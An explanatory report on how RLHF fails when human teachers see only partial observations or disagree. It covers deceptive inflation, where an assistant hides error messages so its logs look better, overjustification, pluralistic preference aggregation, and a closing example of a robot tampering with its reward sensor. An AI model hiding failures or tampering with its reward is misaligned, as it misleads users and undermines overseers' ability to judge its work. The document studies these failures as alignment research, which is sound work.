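*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out the consequences for an AI assistant that installs software while its user sees only a log. The assistant should install a graphics driver and then, if it is worth the risk, CUDA, which needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 to the user, CUDA is worth 10, and a failed attempt to install CUDA is worth −5. The assistant can also add a few characters to its command to suppress error messages. A failure hidden this way is worth −6, because the user dislikes hidden errors.

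The *return* of a sequence of events is the sum of its rewards. The return is 11 for installing both packages, 1 for stopping after the driver, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one. If a log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure. If the user thinks these equally likely, she expects a return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. She therefore prefers this log to one with an error message, which she knows means a return of −4, even when the assistant has hidden a failure.

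In general, the teacher sees an observation $o$ and gives each sequence of events $\xi$ that may lie behind it a probability $B(\xi\mid o)$. She then compares the expected returns of two observations with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(o_1\succ o_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left[(BG)(o_1)-(BG)(o_2)\right]}},\qquad (BG)(o)=\sum_{\xi}B(\xi\mid o)\,G(\xi).$$

Here $G(\xi)$ is the return of $\xi$, and $\beta$ is her reliability, as before. Her belief can be any probability distribution, even one that is inaccurate or doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

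### Training that rewards appearances

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the teacher saw everything that happened. If each sequence always produces the same log, the learner ends up giving every sequence the value of its log, which Lang and colleagues call $G_{\text{obs}}$. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected $G_{\text{obs}}$. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the assistant's options compare as follows:

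| Policy | Expected true return | Expected value of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The second policy is best for the user, but training selects the third. Training would select the second only if the user were at least 5/6 sure that a log with no mention of CUDA meant a hidden failure. An ordinary user could easily be less sure than that.

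Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such a policy can go wrong. The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which its log looks better than it was, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse. Let $E^+(\pi)$ and $E^-(\pi)$ be the averages of these errors under a policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its expected true return, and let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the expected value of its logs. Compared with a reference policy, $\pi$ shows

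- **deceptive inflation** if both $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher, so that it looks better and leads the teacher to overestimate it more;
- **overjustification** if both $E^-$ and $J$ are lower, so that it corrects the teacher's undue pessimism at the expense of what she wants.

Hiding the errors is deceptive inflation. The user overestimates a hidden failure by 3, and failures occur half the time, so $E^+$ is 1.5, compared with 0 if the assistant shows its errors. The definition does not require intent to deceive, so it fits an assistant that merely learned which command earned better feedback.

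Overjustification leaves the teacher better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work in detail. The advisor would learn less from a fifteen-minute report, but they would have the rest of the hour to plan what to do next.

They prove that when each sequence always produces the same observation, a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ must show at least one of these faults, compared with any truly best policy that training would reject. The definitions make it easy to see why. The average difference between how a policy looks and how good it is equals

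$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

The selected policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Either its $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The result would not apply to a teacher who knew the assistant's exact policy and how the computer works, and who reasoned perfectly. Her feedback would be right on average, but she would have little need to compare logs because she could work out the policy's expected return without them.

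If CUDA is unlikely to install, ordinary training cannot find the right policy. Suppose the chance of success is 10 per cent, so that the assistant should stop after installing the driver. Hiding errors always looks better to the user than stopping, because it produces either the same log as stopping or a success message. If the user is 90 per cent sure that a log without CUDA output means a hidden failure, trying CUDA openly looks better still, because it shows that the assistant isn't hiding one. Training then leads the assistant to try CUDA openly, even though the expected true return is −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping.

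### What remains ambiguous when the belief is known

These failures come partly from a wrong model of the teacher, so a natural step is to correct it. Suppose the learner has an exact model of what the teacher believes when she sees each log. It can then determine which returns would explain her comparisons.

We can write her beliefs as a matrix $B$ with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence. For the logs in which the assistant has installed the driver, the columns stand for stopping, hidden failure, visible failure, success with error messages left on, and success with them suppressed. A success produces the same message in either case, and we can suppose that the user thinks the two equally likely. Then

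$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-5\\-4\\11\\11\end{pmatrix},\qquad BG=\begin{pmatrix}-2\\-4\\11\end{pmatrix}.$$

Her comparisons depend on $G$ only through $BG$. If we add to $G$ any $G'$ with $BG'=0$, she gives the same feedback. For example, we can subtract 4 from the return of a success with messages on and add 4 to the return of a success with messages suppressed. The average is still 11, so we can't detect the change from any comparison of logs.

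There is one restriction. If returns are sums of rewards for single states, $G'$ must be such a sum too. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns state rewards into returns by counting how often each state occurs in each sequence, with later occurrences discounted. The returns it can produce form its *image*, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, and the changes that $B$ turns into zero form its *kernel*, $\ker B$. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ explains all the teacher's comparisons if and only if

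$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

for some constant $c$. In words, unlimited comparisons determine the return up to a constant and up to those changes that average out to zero under the teacher's beliefs about every observation. They call the set $\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ the *ambiguity*. The constant is harmless, but a change $G'$ can alter which policy is best.

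With the altered returns of 7 and 15 for the two kinds of success, trying CUDA openly has an expected return of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1.5, and trying it with errors suppressed has an expected return of 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5. A learner that settled on these returns would hide errors, even with a perfect model of the user's beliefs. The comparisons don't limit the size of the change, so it could be 4,000 instead of 4.

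### A return that the learner can recover

In another of the paper's examples, the assistant installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation of NumPy normally leaves no trace in the log. The assistant can ask for a detailed log, but the user finds it annoying. By the paper's formulas, NumPy is worth 5 to her, or 4 with the detailed log, and a failed attempt is worth −1. Suppose that Python is worth 1 and that NumPy installs successfully half the time. Then the assistant should always try to install NumPy without the detailed log, which gains 2 on average over stopping after Python, compared with 1.5 with the detailed log.

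Only the log that mentions Python and nothing else is ambiguous, because the assistant may have stopped there or may have installed NumPy quietly. Suppose the user is suspicious and gives the quiet installation a probability of only 0.1. The log is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 to her, and the learner has to infer the values of the two outcomes, 1 and 6, from that 1.5.

It can do this because three other logs have only one explanation each. If we set the return of doing nothing at 0, a failed attempt at NumPy without Python has a return of −1, and Python followed by a failed attempt has a return of 0. The difference between the last two shows that Python is worth 1. The learner can now solve

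$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times x=1.5,$$

which gives $x=6$, so NumPy must be worth 5. The matrix $B$ still has a kernel, since one row mixes two sequences. But no change in the kernel is also a sum of state rewards, except zero, so the ambiguity vanishes.

Ordinary training goes wrong in this example whatever the user believes. If the assistant continues quietly after Python and succeeds, the log is the same as if it had stopped there, and if it fails, the log is worse. Continuing quietly therefore never looks better to the user than stopping. If she thinks the probability that silence means success is above 0.3, training selects an assistant that stops after Python and lets her think it did more. If she thinks the probability is lower than that, training selects an assistant that produces the detailed log.

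Lang and colleagues tested both examples on a computer, with a simulated teacher who followed the formula exactly. They fitted a reward for each state to the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences, and then computed the best policy for those rewards. They compared ordinary training with a version that had the correct belief matrix:

| Task and teacher's belief | Best policy | Ordinary training | Training with the belief matrix |
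|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success; suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.5 | Try openly | Try and hide errors | Try and hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% success; suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.9 | Stop after the driver | Try openly | Stop after the driver |
| NumPy, 50% success; trusts silence with probability 0.9 | Try quietly | Stop after Python | Try quietly |
| NumPy, 50% success; trusts silence with probability 0.1 | Try quietly | Try with detailed log | Try quietly |

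Each result was the same in all ten training runs. Ordinary training failed every time, and knowing the belief matrix helped in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the two kinds of success are tied. They are also tied in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the good result to luck. The experiments confirm that the mathematics works on tasks with a handful of states, but they involved no real people and no language model.

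Knowing the teacher's beliefs can even lead a learner to choose worse actions if some ambiguity remains. Suppose there are three actions. Two look the same to the teacher and are worth 1 each, while the third is worth 2. If the teacher thinks the two lookalikes are equally probable, ordinary training values both at 1 and correctly chooses the third action. A learner that models her beliefs could equally well conclude that one lookalike is worth 5 and the other −3, and choose the one it values at 5.

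### Beliefs about features

Nobody forms a probability distribution over every sequence of events that could lie behind a log with thousands of lines. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs by *features*, which are the properties of behaviour that the teacher cares about. Each sequence $\xi$ has a list of true feature strengths, $\lambda(\xi)$. Each observation $o$ has a list $\epsilon(o)$ of the strengths that the teacher believes to be present. If $R$ lists how much she likes each feature, then

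$$G(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda(\xi)_\omega R_\omega,\qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon(o)_\omega R_\omega.$$

The first sum is the behaviour's true value to her, and the second is the score she gives it. The main theory assumes these scores are known, and an appendix covers comparisons. A *human belief model* consists of the features, the true strengths, the believed strengths and any known restrictions on $R$. Beliefs about whole sequences are a special case in which the features are single steps.

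In one example, a learner wants to write stories for a child. It knows that children care about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. One story has non-linearity and a moral lesson, each with strength 1, and the child scores it 1. Another has the same two features with strengths 3 and 2, and the child scores it 4. The only weights that fit both scores are 2 for non-linearity and −1 for moral lessons. A story with a moral lesson and rule-breaking scores −3, and one with a moral lesson and scariness scores 0, so the weights are −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four scores are enough to predict how much the child will like any story. If the learner knew beforehand that the weights for scariness and moral lessons are always opposite, three scores would be enough.

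Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if, for every sequence, all lists of weights that fit the teacher's scores and obey the known restrictions give the same return. By definition, a complete model leaves no ambiguity. They prove that a model is complete if we can build the true feature strengths of every possible sequence by adding and subtracting multiples of the strengths that the teacher believes she has seen. If the weights are unrestricted, this condition is also necessary.

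A learner can infer what an evaluator values even when her beliefs are false, if it knows what she believes. Suppose she scores short pieces of code, and one contains a security hole that she misses. If she never notices a hole in any piece, the learner can't tell from her scores how much she minds them, and might conclude that she likes them. Now suppose she notices a hole in a second valid piece and scores it −3, but gives the first piece a 2 because she thinks it is valid and has no hole. A security hole must then be worth −5 to her. The learner can conclude that the first piece is worth −3 by her own standards, provided it knows that the piece contains a hole, that she missed it, and that she noticed the other one.

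That is a lot to know about a teacher, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement. One belief model *covers* another if, for every list of weights allowed in the second, some list in the first produces the same returns and the same scores. They prove that if a complete model covers the teacher's true belief model, any weights in the covering model that fit her scores give the correct return. The learner then does not need to know which features she uses.

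These two conditions are in tension. Adding features to a model lets it cover more possible teachers but never reduces its ambiguity. Each new score can determine at most one combination of weights, so a model with thousands of features may need thousands of suitably varied observations or strong restrictions on the weights.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A teacher also has beliefs about what an AI system would do next, and these can influence her feedback even if she sees everything that has happened so far. For example, a car might have a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer road inland to the same destination. A teacher who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road. If the trained car follows her preference but drives clumsily, it could go over the edge.

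Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, adapt the regret formula to this case by replacing the best possible decisions with the policy $\pi_b$ that the teacher imagines the agent will follow:

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\left[\sum_{\sigma_1}\gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\sigma_2}\gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\right]}}.$$

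The advantage $A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ now assumes that the agent otherwise follows $\pi_b$, and $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$.

To test whether people judge this way, they recruited 259 participants online and showed them videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster and made manoeuvres that would be dangerous if done badly.

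After checks on attention and confidence, 146 participants remained, and the analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car did ($p=0.015$). The effect size was 0.31, so if we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

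The study is good evidence that beliefs about an agent can shift preferences, but weaker evidence of how much they do. The checks removed more than 40% of participants, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. A video of a crash might change how confident people feel, so selecting answers by confidence could have made the effect look larger or smaller than it is. The study also doesn't show that people follow the formula above, since many other formulas would predict a shift in the same direction.

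Dandekar and colleagues also ask what a teacher *ought* to believe. They argue that the ideal belief for a given set of comparisons is the one that leads to the best policy after training. If the agent can learn to act perfectly and the comparisons are unlimited and noise-free, the teacher should assume perfect behaviour. Otherwise she should base her judgements on what the agent will be able to do, though she may have no way of knowing this.

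They prove a limit on the damage from one mistake. Suppose the teacher's estimate of the long-run value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by $\delta$. Then the expected return of the trained policy is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

below that of the best policy training could have produced. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 costs no more than 10. The proof assumes that she compares single steps without noise and that the learner can store a separate decision for each state and obeys every preference. These conditions are far from those of training a large model.

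A simulation relaxed some of these assumptions. An agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid with two deadly cliff squares, making a fixed share of its moves at random. A simulated teacher gave preferences suited to the share she believed was random. When no moves were random, the average return was 7.92 if she knew this and 3.47 if she thought half were random. When half were random, the average return was −7.36 if she knew this and −8.45 if she thought none were, because the agent then learned to walk too close to the cliffs. The true belief gave the best return at three of the four shares of random moves tested. The exception was 10 per cent, where assuming no random moves gave a higher return.

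Unknown beliefs create another tie for a learner that wants to know what the teacher values. Suppose a safe trip on the cliff road is worth 10 and the inland road is worth 6. One teacher thinks the car will crash on the cliff road 5 per cent of the time and values a crash at −100. Another puts the chance at 1 per cent and values a crash at −540. Both expect 4.5 from the cliff road, so they prefer the inland road equally often. If the true chance is 1 per cent, the car should take the cliff road for the first teacher, for whom it is worth 8.9, but the inland road for the second, for whom the cliff road is still worth 4.5. Asking the teachers to judge a video of a crash would distinguish them, but the videos that participants compared in the driving study showed only legal driving.

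### Where the belief model comes from

Every result that recovers the return assumes the learner already has a model of the teacher's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero and the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by a sufficiently small amount $\rho$, the error in the inferred return is at most $\rho$ times a number that depends on the true matrix and the size of the true return.

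That number can be large. In the NumPy example, the user values a log that mentions only Python 0.5 more than Python alone. If the learner assumes she assigns probability $q$ to a quiet installation of NumPy, it infers that NumPy is worth $0.5/q$ to her. The correct $q$ of 0.1 gives 5, 0.11 gives about 4.5, and 0.5 gives 1.

A learner that assumes 0.5 will never find out that its assumption is wrong. Suppose one user doubts silent logs and values a quiet installation at 5. Another finds silence and success equally compatible, values a quiet installation at 1, and likes to read the details. Both users value the ambiguous log at 1.5 and agree on the value of every other log, so they answer every comparison of logs the same way. The first user wants the quiet installation. For the second user, the quiet installation gains nothing on average over stopping, while the detailed installation gains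 1.5.

Assuming that the user is rational does not break this tie. A rational user works out her belief by Bayes' rule, but the result depends on what she expected the assistant to do before she saw the log. Two users with different experience of software can therefore reach different beliefs without either making a mistake, so the tie can arise without a strange planner of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann consider.

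Lang and Forré show how little the feedback restricts the belief model by constructing one with a single feature, "goodness". Its true strength in any sequence is the return, and its believed strength in any observation is the teacher's score. This model always fits the scores, and it would fit them equally well with any other return function in place of the true one, since the scores don't depend on which is used. The model is also complete unless all the scores are zero, because only one weight for goodness fits the scores. Completeness therefore guarantees that the learner will reach a single answer, but whether that answer is correct depends on the belief model.

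They propose getting the model from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad range of data. Its internal features would describe both what happened and what the teacher believes happened. They hope these features are rich enough to cover the teacher's own. This holds if one fixed linear formula turns the network's features into hers, both for what happened and for what she believes happened.

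Research on sparse autoencoders, which find linear maps from a language model's internal states to features that people can interpret, gives some evidence that such formulas exist, though the evidence is better for concepts than for beliefs. A network may well represent "this code has a security hole" in a form that translates into the evaluator's concept. To cover her belief model, it must also represent that she will overlook this particular hole, and the same formula must translate that correctly. Lang and Forré describe their work as theoretical and the proposal as preliminary, and leave empirical progress to future work.

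Feedback alone could not test the proposal, since a wrong belief model might predict the evaluator's scores perfectly. A test would need cases where researchers know both what happened and what she believed, such as code in which they planted holes and then asked her what she noticed. Even if the model did well on these cases, it might not describe her beliefs about work that is too difficult for the researchers to check, which is the work Lang and Forré want to use it for.

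## When feedback comes from many teachers

So far, this report has assumed that one teacher gives all the feedback. Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many people without recording who made each one, then fit a single reward function as if they all came from one teacher. This creates a further ambiguity, because comparisons from people who disagree can be identical to those from one person who can't decide.

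If thousands of users of a cooking assistant each compare a brief answer with a detailed one, and each kind wins half the time, their preferences could take at least two forms. Every user may be undecided, valuing both kinds at 5 and picking at random. Or half the users may value a brief answer at 10 and a detailed one at 0, while the other half value them the other way round. By the Bradley-Terry formula, users in these two groups almost always pick their favourite, but the pooled record is still 50/50.

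The assistant could also ask each user which kind she wants before answering, which costs her 1 in annoyance. The average utility of each policy is then:

| | Always brief | Always detailed | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user is undecided | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Two camps with firm preferences | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Asking is the worst policy in the first case and by far the best in the second. Having unnamed users make more comparisons of brief and detailed answers would not change the relative odds of the two cases.

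Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) add a third explanation in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* The users might have preferred to answer "it depends" but chosen at random because the form required a choice. The paper proves that pooled two-way comparisons determine only how often each option wins. A 70/30 record is therefore ambiguous too, since each user might pick the brief answer 70 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent of users might always pick it and the rest never.

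Asking the same user the same question twice separates the undecided users from the two camps, because an undecided user contradicts herself half the time and a firm one almost never does. If users in each camp picked their favourite nine times in ten, two random users would disagree 50 per cent of the time, but a user would disagree with herself only 18 per cent of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these rates measures exactly how much of the disagreement is stable.

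Repeating a question does not identify users who have no preference but are forced to choose, because their random answers look just like indecision. A "no preference" button would identify them, but it would not separate undecided users from the two camps, so the learner needs both the button and repeated questions. The proofs also assume that a user's second answer does not depend on her first. A user who remembers and repeats her first answer would appear to have a firm preference even if she had none.

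### What the learner does with a divided pool

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out which reward function a learner ends up with when it fits a single one to feedback from teachers who disagree. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the teacher's identity. In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

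They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks the options by their *Borda count*, which is also the name of a well-known voting rule. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, the Borda count of $a$ among $n$ options is

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}p(a,b),$$

where a comparison of $a$ with itself counts as ½. At the best fit, the number of wins that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for each option equals the number it actually had, so options that win more often get higher rewards.

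With a single Bradley-Terry teacher, this ranking matches her rewards. In a divided pool, it can differ from the ranking by average utility. One of the paper's proofs uses the following numbers, which could describe a canteen that has to choose one dish for everyone:

| | Curry | Soup | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60% of diners | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 30% of diners | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 10% of diners | 0 | 1 | 2 |
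| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The curry has more than twice the average utility of the soup, and 60 per cent of diners prefer it to either of the other dishes. A learner trained on pooled comparisons would still choose the soup, because 90 per cent of diners prefer soup to bread by one point, and each of those preferences counts as much as a preference for the curry by 7 or 8 points.

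If the canteen removed bread from the list, curry would beat soup by 0.55 to 0.45, even though nobody's opinion of either had changed. The ranking also depends on how often each option appears in the comparisons, and more data would not correct this. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, using rewards they had estimated from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. A different mix of comparisons would change the Borda count ranking for 306 of the questions and the winner for 136.

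Diners also have a reason to lie. If the curry lovers claimed to prefer bread to soup, the soup's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and the curry would win. The learner would then have the same record as if 70 per cent of diners really preferred bread to soup, so pooling also leaves the learner unable to tell honest teachers from strategic ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks options by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option's utility. The canteen does not meet this condition, because diners disagree far more about curry than about soup.

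### Why anonymous answers do not reveal the average

One might expect a better fitting procedure to solve the canteen's problem. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call satisfying users on average a minimal requirement and note that it is unclear whether standard methods meet it.

Shirali and colleagues also choose average reward as the target when one policy has to serve several types of user. Adding 100 to all of one type's rewards would not change that type's answers, but it could change which option a rule such as "help the worst-off type" selects. Only weighted averages avoid this problem, and weighting users equally is the natural choice if a point of reward means the same for everyone.

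But no method can reliably rank options by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for teachers who never make mistakes. Shirali and colleagues prove it for teachers whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, or any other in which choice probabilities vary smoothly with reward. Their result holds even though a single teacher's mistakes reveal how far apart two options are for her.

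We can see why by comparing two populations that choose between an old and a new style of answer. In the first population, 90 per cent of users pick the new style 55 per cent of the time, and the others pick it 5 per cent of the time. In the second, the corresponding figures are 45 and 95 per cent. The new style wins half of all comparisons in both:

$$0.9\times0.55+0.1\times0.05=0.5,\qquad 0.9\times0.45+0.1\times0.95=0.5.$$

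By the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority in the first population values the new style 0.20 more than the old one, while the minority values it 2.94 less. The average difference is −0.11, so the assistant should keep the old style. In the second population, all the signs are reversed, so it should switch to the new style.

The general proof starts with any population, multiplies all its rewards by a large number, and adds enough indifferent users to restore the original averages. This can bring the record as close to 50/50 as we like without changing the best option.

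### Linking answers to people

If the record shows which two answers came from the same person, the learner can estimate how much teachers differ. Shirali and colleagues use this to improve direct preference optimisation, which otherwise treats all teachers as if they had the average reward. Their version corrects for the variance between teachers, which the usual kinds of estimator cannot do with anonymous data.

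The correction is only approximate, and it does not help with the two populations above. If each user answers the question twice, the probability that she picks the new style both times is

$$0.9\times0.55^2+0.1\times0.05^2=0.2725$$

in the first population, and $0.9\times0.45^2+0.1\times0.95^2$ gives the same number in the second. A third answer from each user would separate them, because three choices of the new style in a row have a probability of 15.0 per cent in the first population and 16.8 per cent in the second. Other populations would still be tied after three answers. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, two-way comparisons cannot identify users' underlying preferences if each user gives only finitely many answers, even with infinitely many users. Rankings of three or more responses can, even if they are incomplete.

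The learner can recover the average if every type of user answers every question. Shirali and colleagues prove this for Bradley-Terry teachers with a method that uses only the unanimous answers. The probability that all types choose one option is the product of their separate probabilities, so the odds between a unanimous vote for $b$ and one for $a$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } b)}{P(\text{all choose } a)}=e^{\sum_u\left[r_u(b)-r_u(a)\right]},$$

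where $r_u$ is the reward function of type $u$. Dividing the sum in the exponent by the number of types gives the average difference in reward. Suppose a panel of ten users represents each of the two populations, with nine from the majority and one from the minority. The new style would get 24 per cent of the unanimous votes in the first population and 76 per cent in the second.

Such a panel would be unanimous only about once in a thousand questions. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for any method that trains the policy directly on the answers and is sure to find the best policy given unlimited data. Any such method must discard every question on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results, which uses all the answers but needs more training and storage.

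They also tested training on unanimous answers with a language model, Llama-3-8B, and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. After ordinary training on anonymous answers, the reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. Training on unanimous answers raised this to 93.9 per cent. The gain is modest, and the test made unanimous answers easy to get by drawing new answers from the simulated users until all three agreed.

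### A good fit can hide a conflict

Developers may not notice that their teachers disagree. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (ICML 2026) claims that if subgroups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons cannot determine both who belongs to each subgroup and what each subgroup wants, however large the sample.

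It supports this with two simulations in which teachers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In the first, two subgroups have opposing preferences about five attributes, and a single reward model fitted to the pool gives almost no weight to any attribute. Its mean squared error is 0.008 on the whole pool but 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups, about eight times as large. In the second, as the difference between the subgroups increases from 0 to 3 on the scale used, the ratio of the error within subgroups to the error on the pool rises from 1.08 to 4.32.

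These results show that one reward model can fit a divided pool well and still misjudge everyone in it. This failure comes from using a wrong model and does not prove that the preferences are non-identifiable, since a learner that allowed for two subgroups might recover more from the same data. No simulation could show that a larger sample would never help, so this part of the claim needs proofs like those of Shirali and colleagues. A larger sample clearly would not help if two subgroups were equally large and exactly opposed, because every comparison would come out at 50/50 however strong their preferences were. Simulated data cannot show how often real users are so sharply divided.

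The position paper proposes that researchers report the make-up of the subgroups, the results within each, the size of the identification gap, and how much the conclusions depend on the assumed mixture. The last would be especially useful because it would show when a conclusion comes from the prior. Results within subgroups are harder to report because anonymous records do not show who belongs to which subgroup.

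Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect disagreement without knowing who gave each judgement. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of utilities, and a wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in utility in the mixed data, compared with 89 per cent for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone.

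They then judged each answer by the low end of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, this reduced how often the model preferred the harmful answer, from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent of cases. Ordinary training on the same mixed data gave 25.1 per cent.

This method cannot break the tie in the cooking example, though. If two answers have the same average utility, the model predicts that each will win half of the comparisons between them, whether their distributions are narrow or wide. It can detect a disputed answer only from comparisons with other answers, and then only if the distributions have roughly the shape it assumes.

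### What names leave undecided

If developers record who gave each answer, the learner can tell whether users are undecided or split into two camps. With enough answers from each person, it can fit a separate reward function for each person. It can also choose whom to ask. But Saravanan and colleagues note that a lasting difference between two teachers may come from different standards of judgement or different readings of the task, rather than from wanting different things. One user may always choose the brief answer because she likes brevity, and another because she thinks the instructions asked for a summary.

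Knowing which teacher gave each piece of feedback does not resolve the ambiguities that exist with a single teacher. If the woman with the cupboard signed every button press, the learner still would not know whether she wanted her things stored or only wanted a clear floor. Similarly, putting Alice's name on every poker hand would not rule out her mirror image.

The context can also change within one person. If a teacher judges by helpfulness on some days and by caution on others, her answers also combine different criteria, and a learner that fits one reward function to them will again rank the options by Borda count.

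Even a teacher whose standards never change may have several priorities. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that a learner cannot identify the weights of certain priorities from local pairwise comparisons, because her answers give no evidence about them. Other priorities do affect her answers, but a learner that assumes the wrong structure will misread those answers. The paper suggests giving the learner the teacher's priorities in advance and letting it interpret her answers in their light, but someone would first have to find out what those priorities are.

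## Evidence that can separate the hypotheses

The tidying robot can break the tie between models A and B in one evening. It hides the clutter as usual, waits for the teacher to come home, and opens the cupboard in front of her. Under model A she wants only a clear floor, so the full cupboard makes no difference to her and she presses "good" with probability 0.9. Under model B she wants her things stored and now sees that they are not, so she presses "good" only by mistake, with probability 0.1. Model C also gives 0.1. Starting from the probabilities after the sixth evening, the result would be:

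| | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.661 | 0.331 | 0.008 | 2 to 1 |
| If she presses "good" | 0.946 | 0.053 | 0.001 | 18 to 1 |
| If she presses "bad" | 0.178 | 0.802 | 0.020 | 2 to 9 |

One button press with the door open changes the odds by a factor of nine, whereas six evenings with the door shut left them unchanged. After a "bad", the robot should start storing things, because she wants this under both models B and C, which together have a probability of 0.82. If she might have pressed the wrong button, the robot can repeat the test, and a second "bad" brings the odds to 2 to 81.

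The test assumes that showing the teacher the cupboard doesn't change her rule for pressing "good" or "bad". A teacher who wanted only a clear floor might press "bad" because she disliked being called over to look, and the robot would mistake her for the teacher in model B. The robot could check for this by storing everything and then opening the cupboard. The annoyed teacher would probably press "bad" again, while the teacher in model B would press "good".

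### A teacher whom no test exposes

Now consider the mirror image of model B. This teacher wants her things anywhere except where they belong, and she presses "good" for what she dislikes and "bad" for what she likes. If $\Omega$ is the rule that turns wishes into feedback in model B, her rule is $\Omega^-(s,\alpha,h,u)=\Omega(s,\alpha,h,-u)$. Her utility function is $-u_B$, so

$$\Omega^-(s,\alpha,h,-u_B)=\Omega(s,\alpha,h,u_B).$$

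When the cupboard is shut, she wrongly believes her things are in their place, dislikes this, and presses "good". When the robot opens the door, she is pleased to see the mess and presses "bad". If the robot asks what she wants, she reverses that feedback too and says she wants her things stored.

A teacher who signals the opposite of what she wants is Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, applied to feedback. If the learner initially considers her a thousand times less likely than the teacher in model B, a "bad" press in front of the open cupboard makes both more probable by the same factor, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 against her. The two teachers are equally likely to give any particular feedback for every state, action and history, so no other test can change the odds either. Only a normative assumption can exclude her, such as that people rarely signal the opposite of what they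 want.

### Reports from another place

The open cupboard helps because the teacher judges the same situation from a better position. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar remedy for faulty reward signals. In its model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but in some states the robot observes a different number. For example, a house robot might short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so that it observes the maximum reward.

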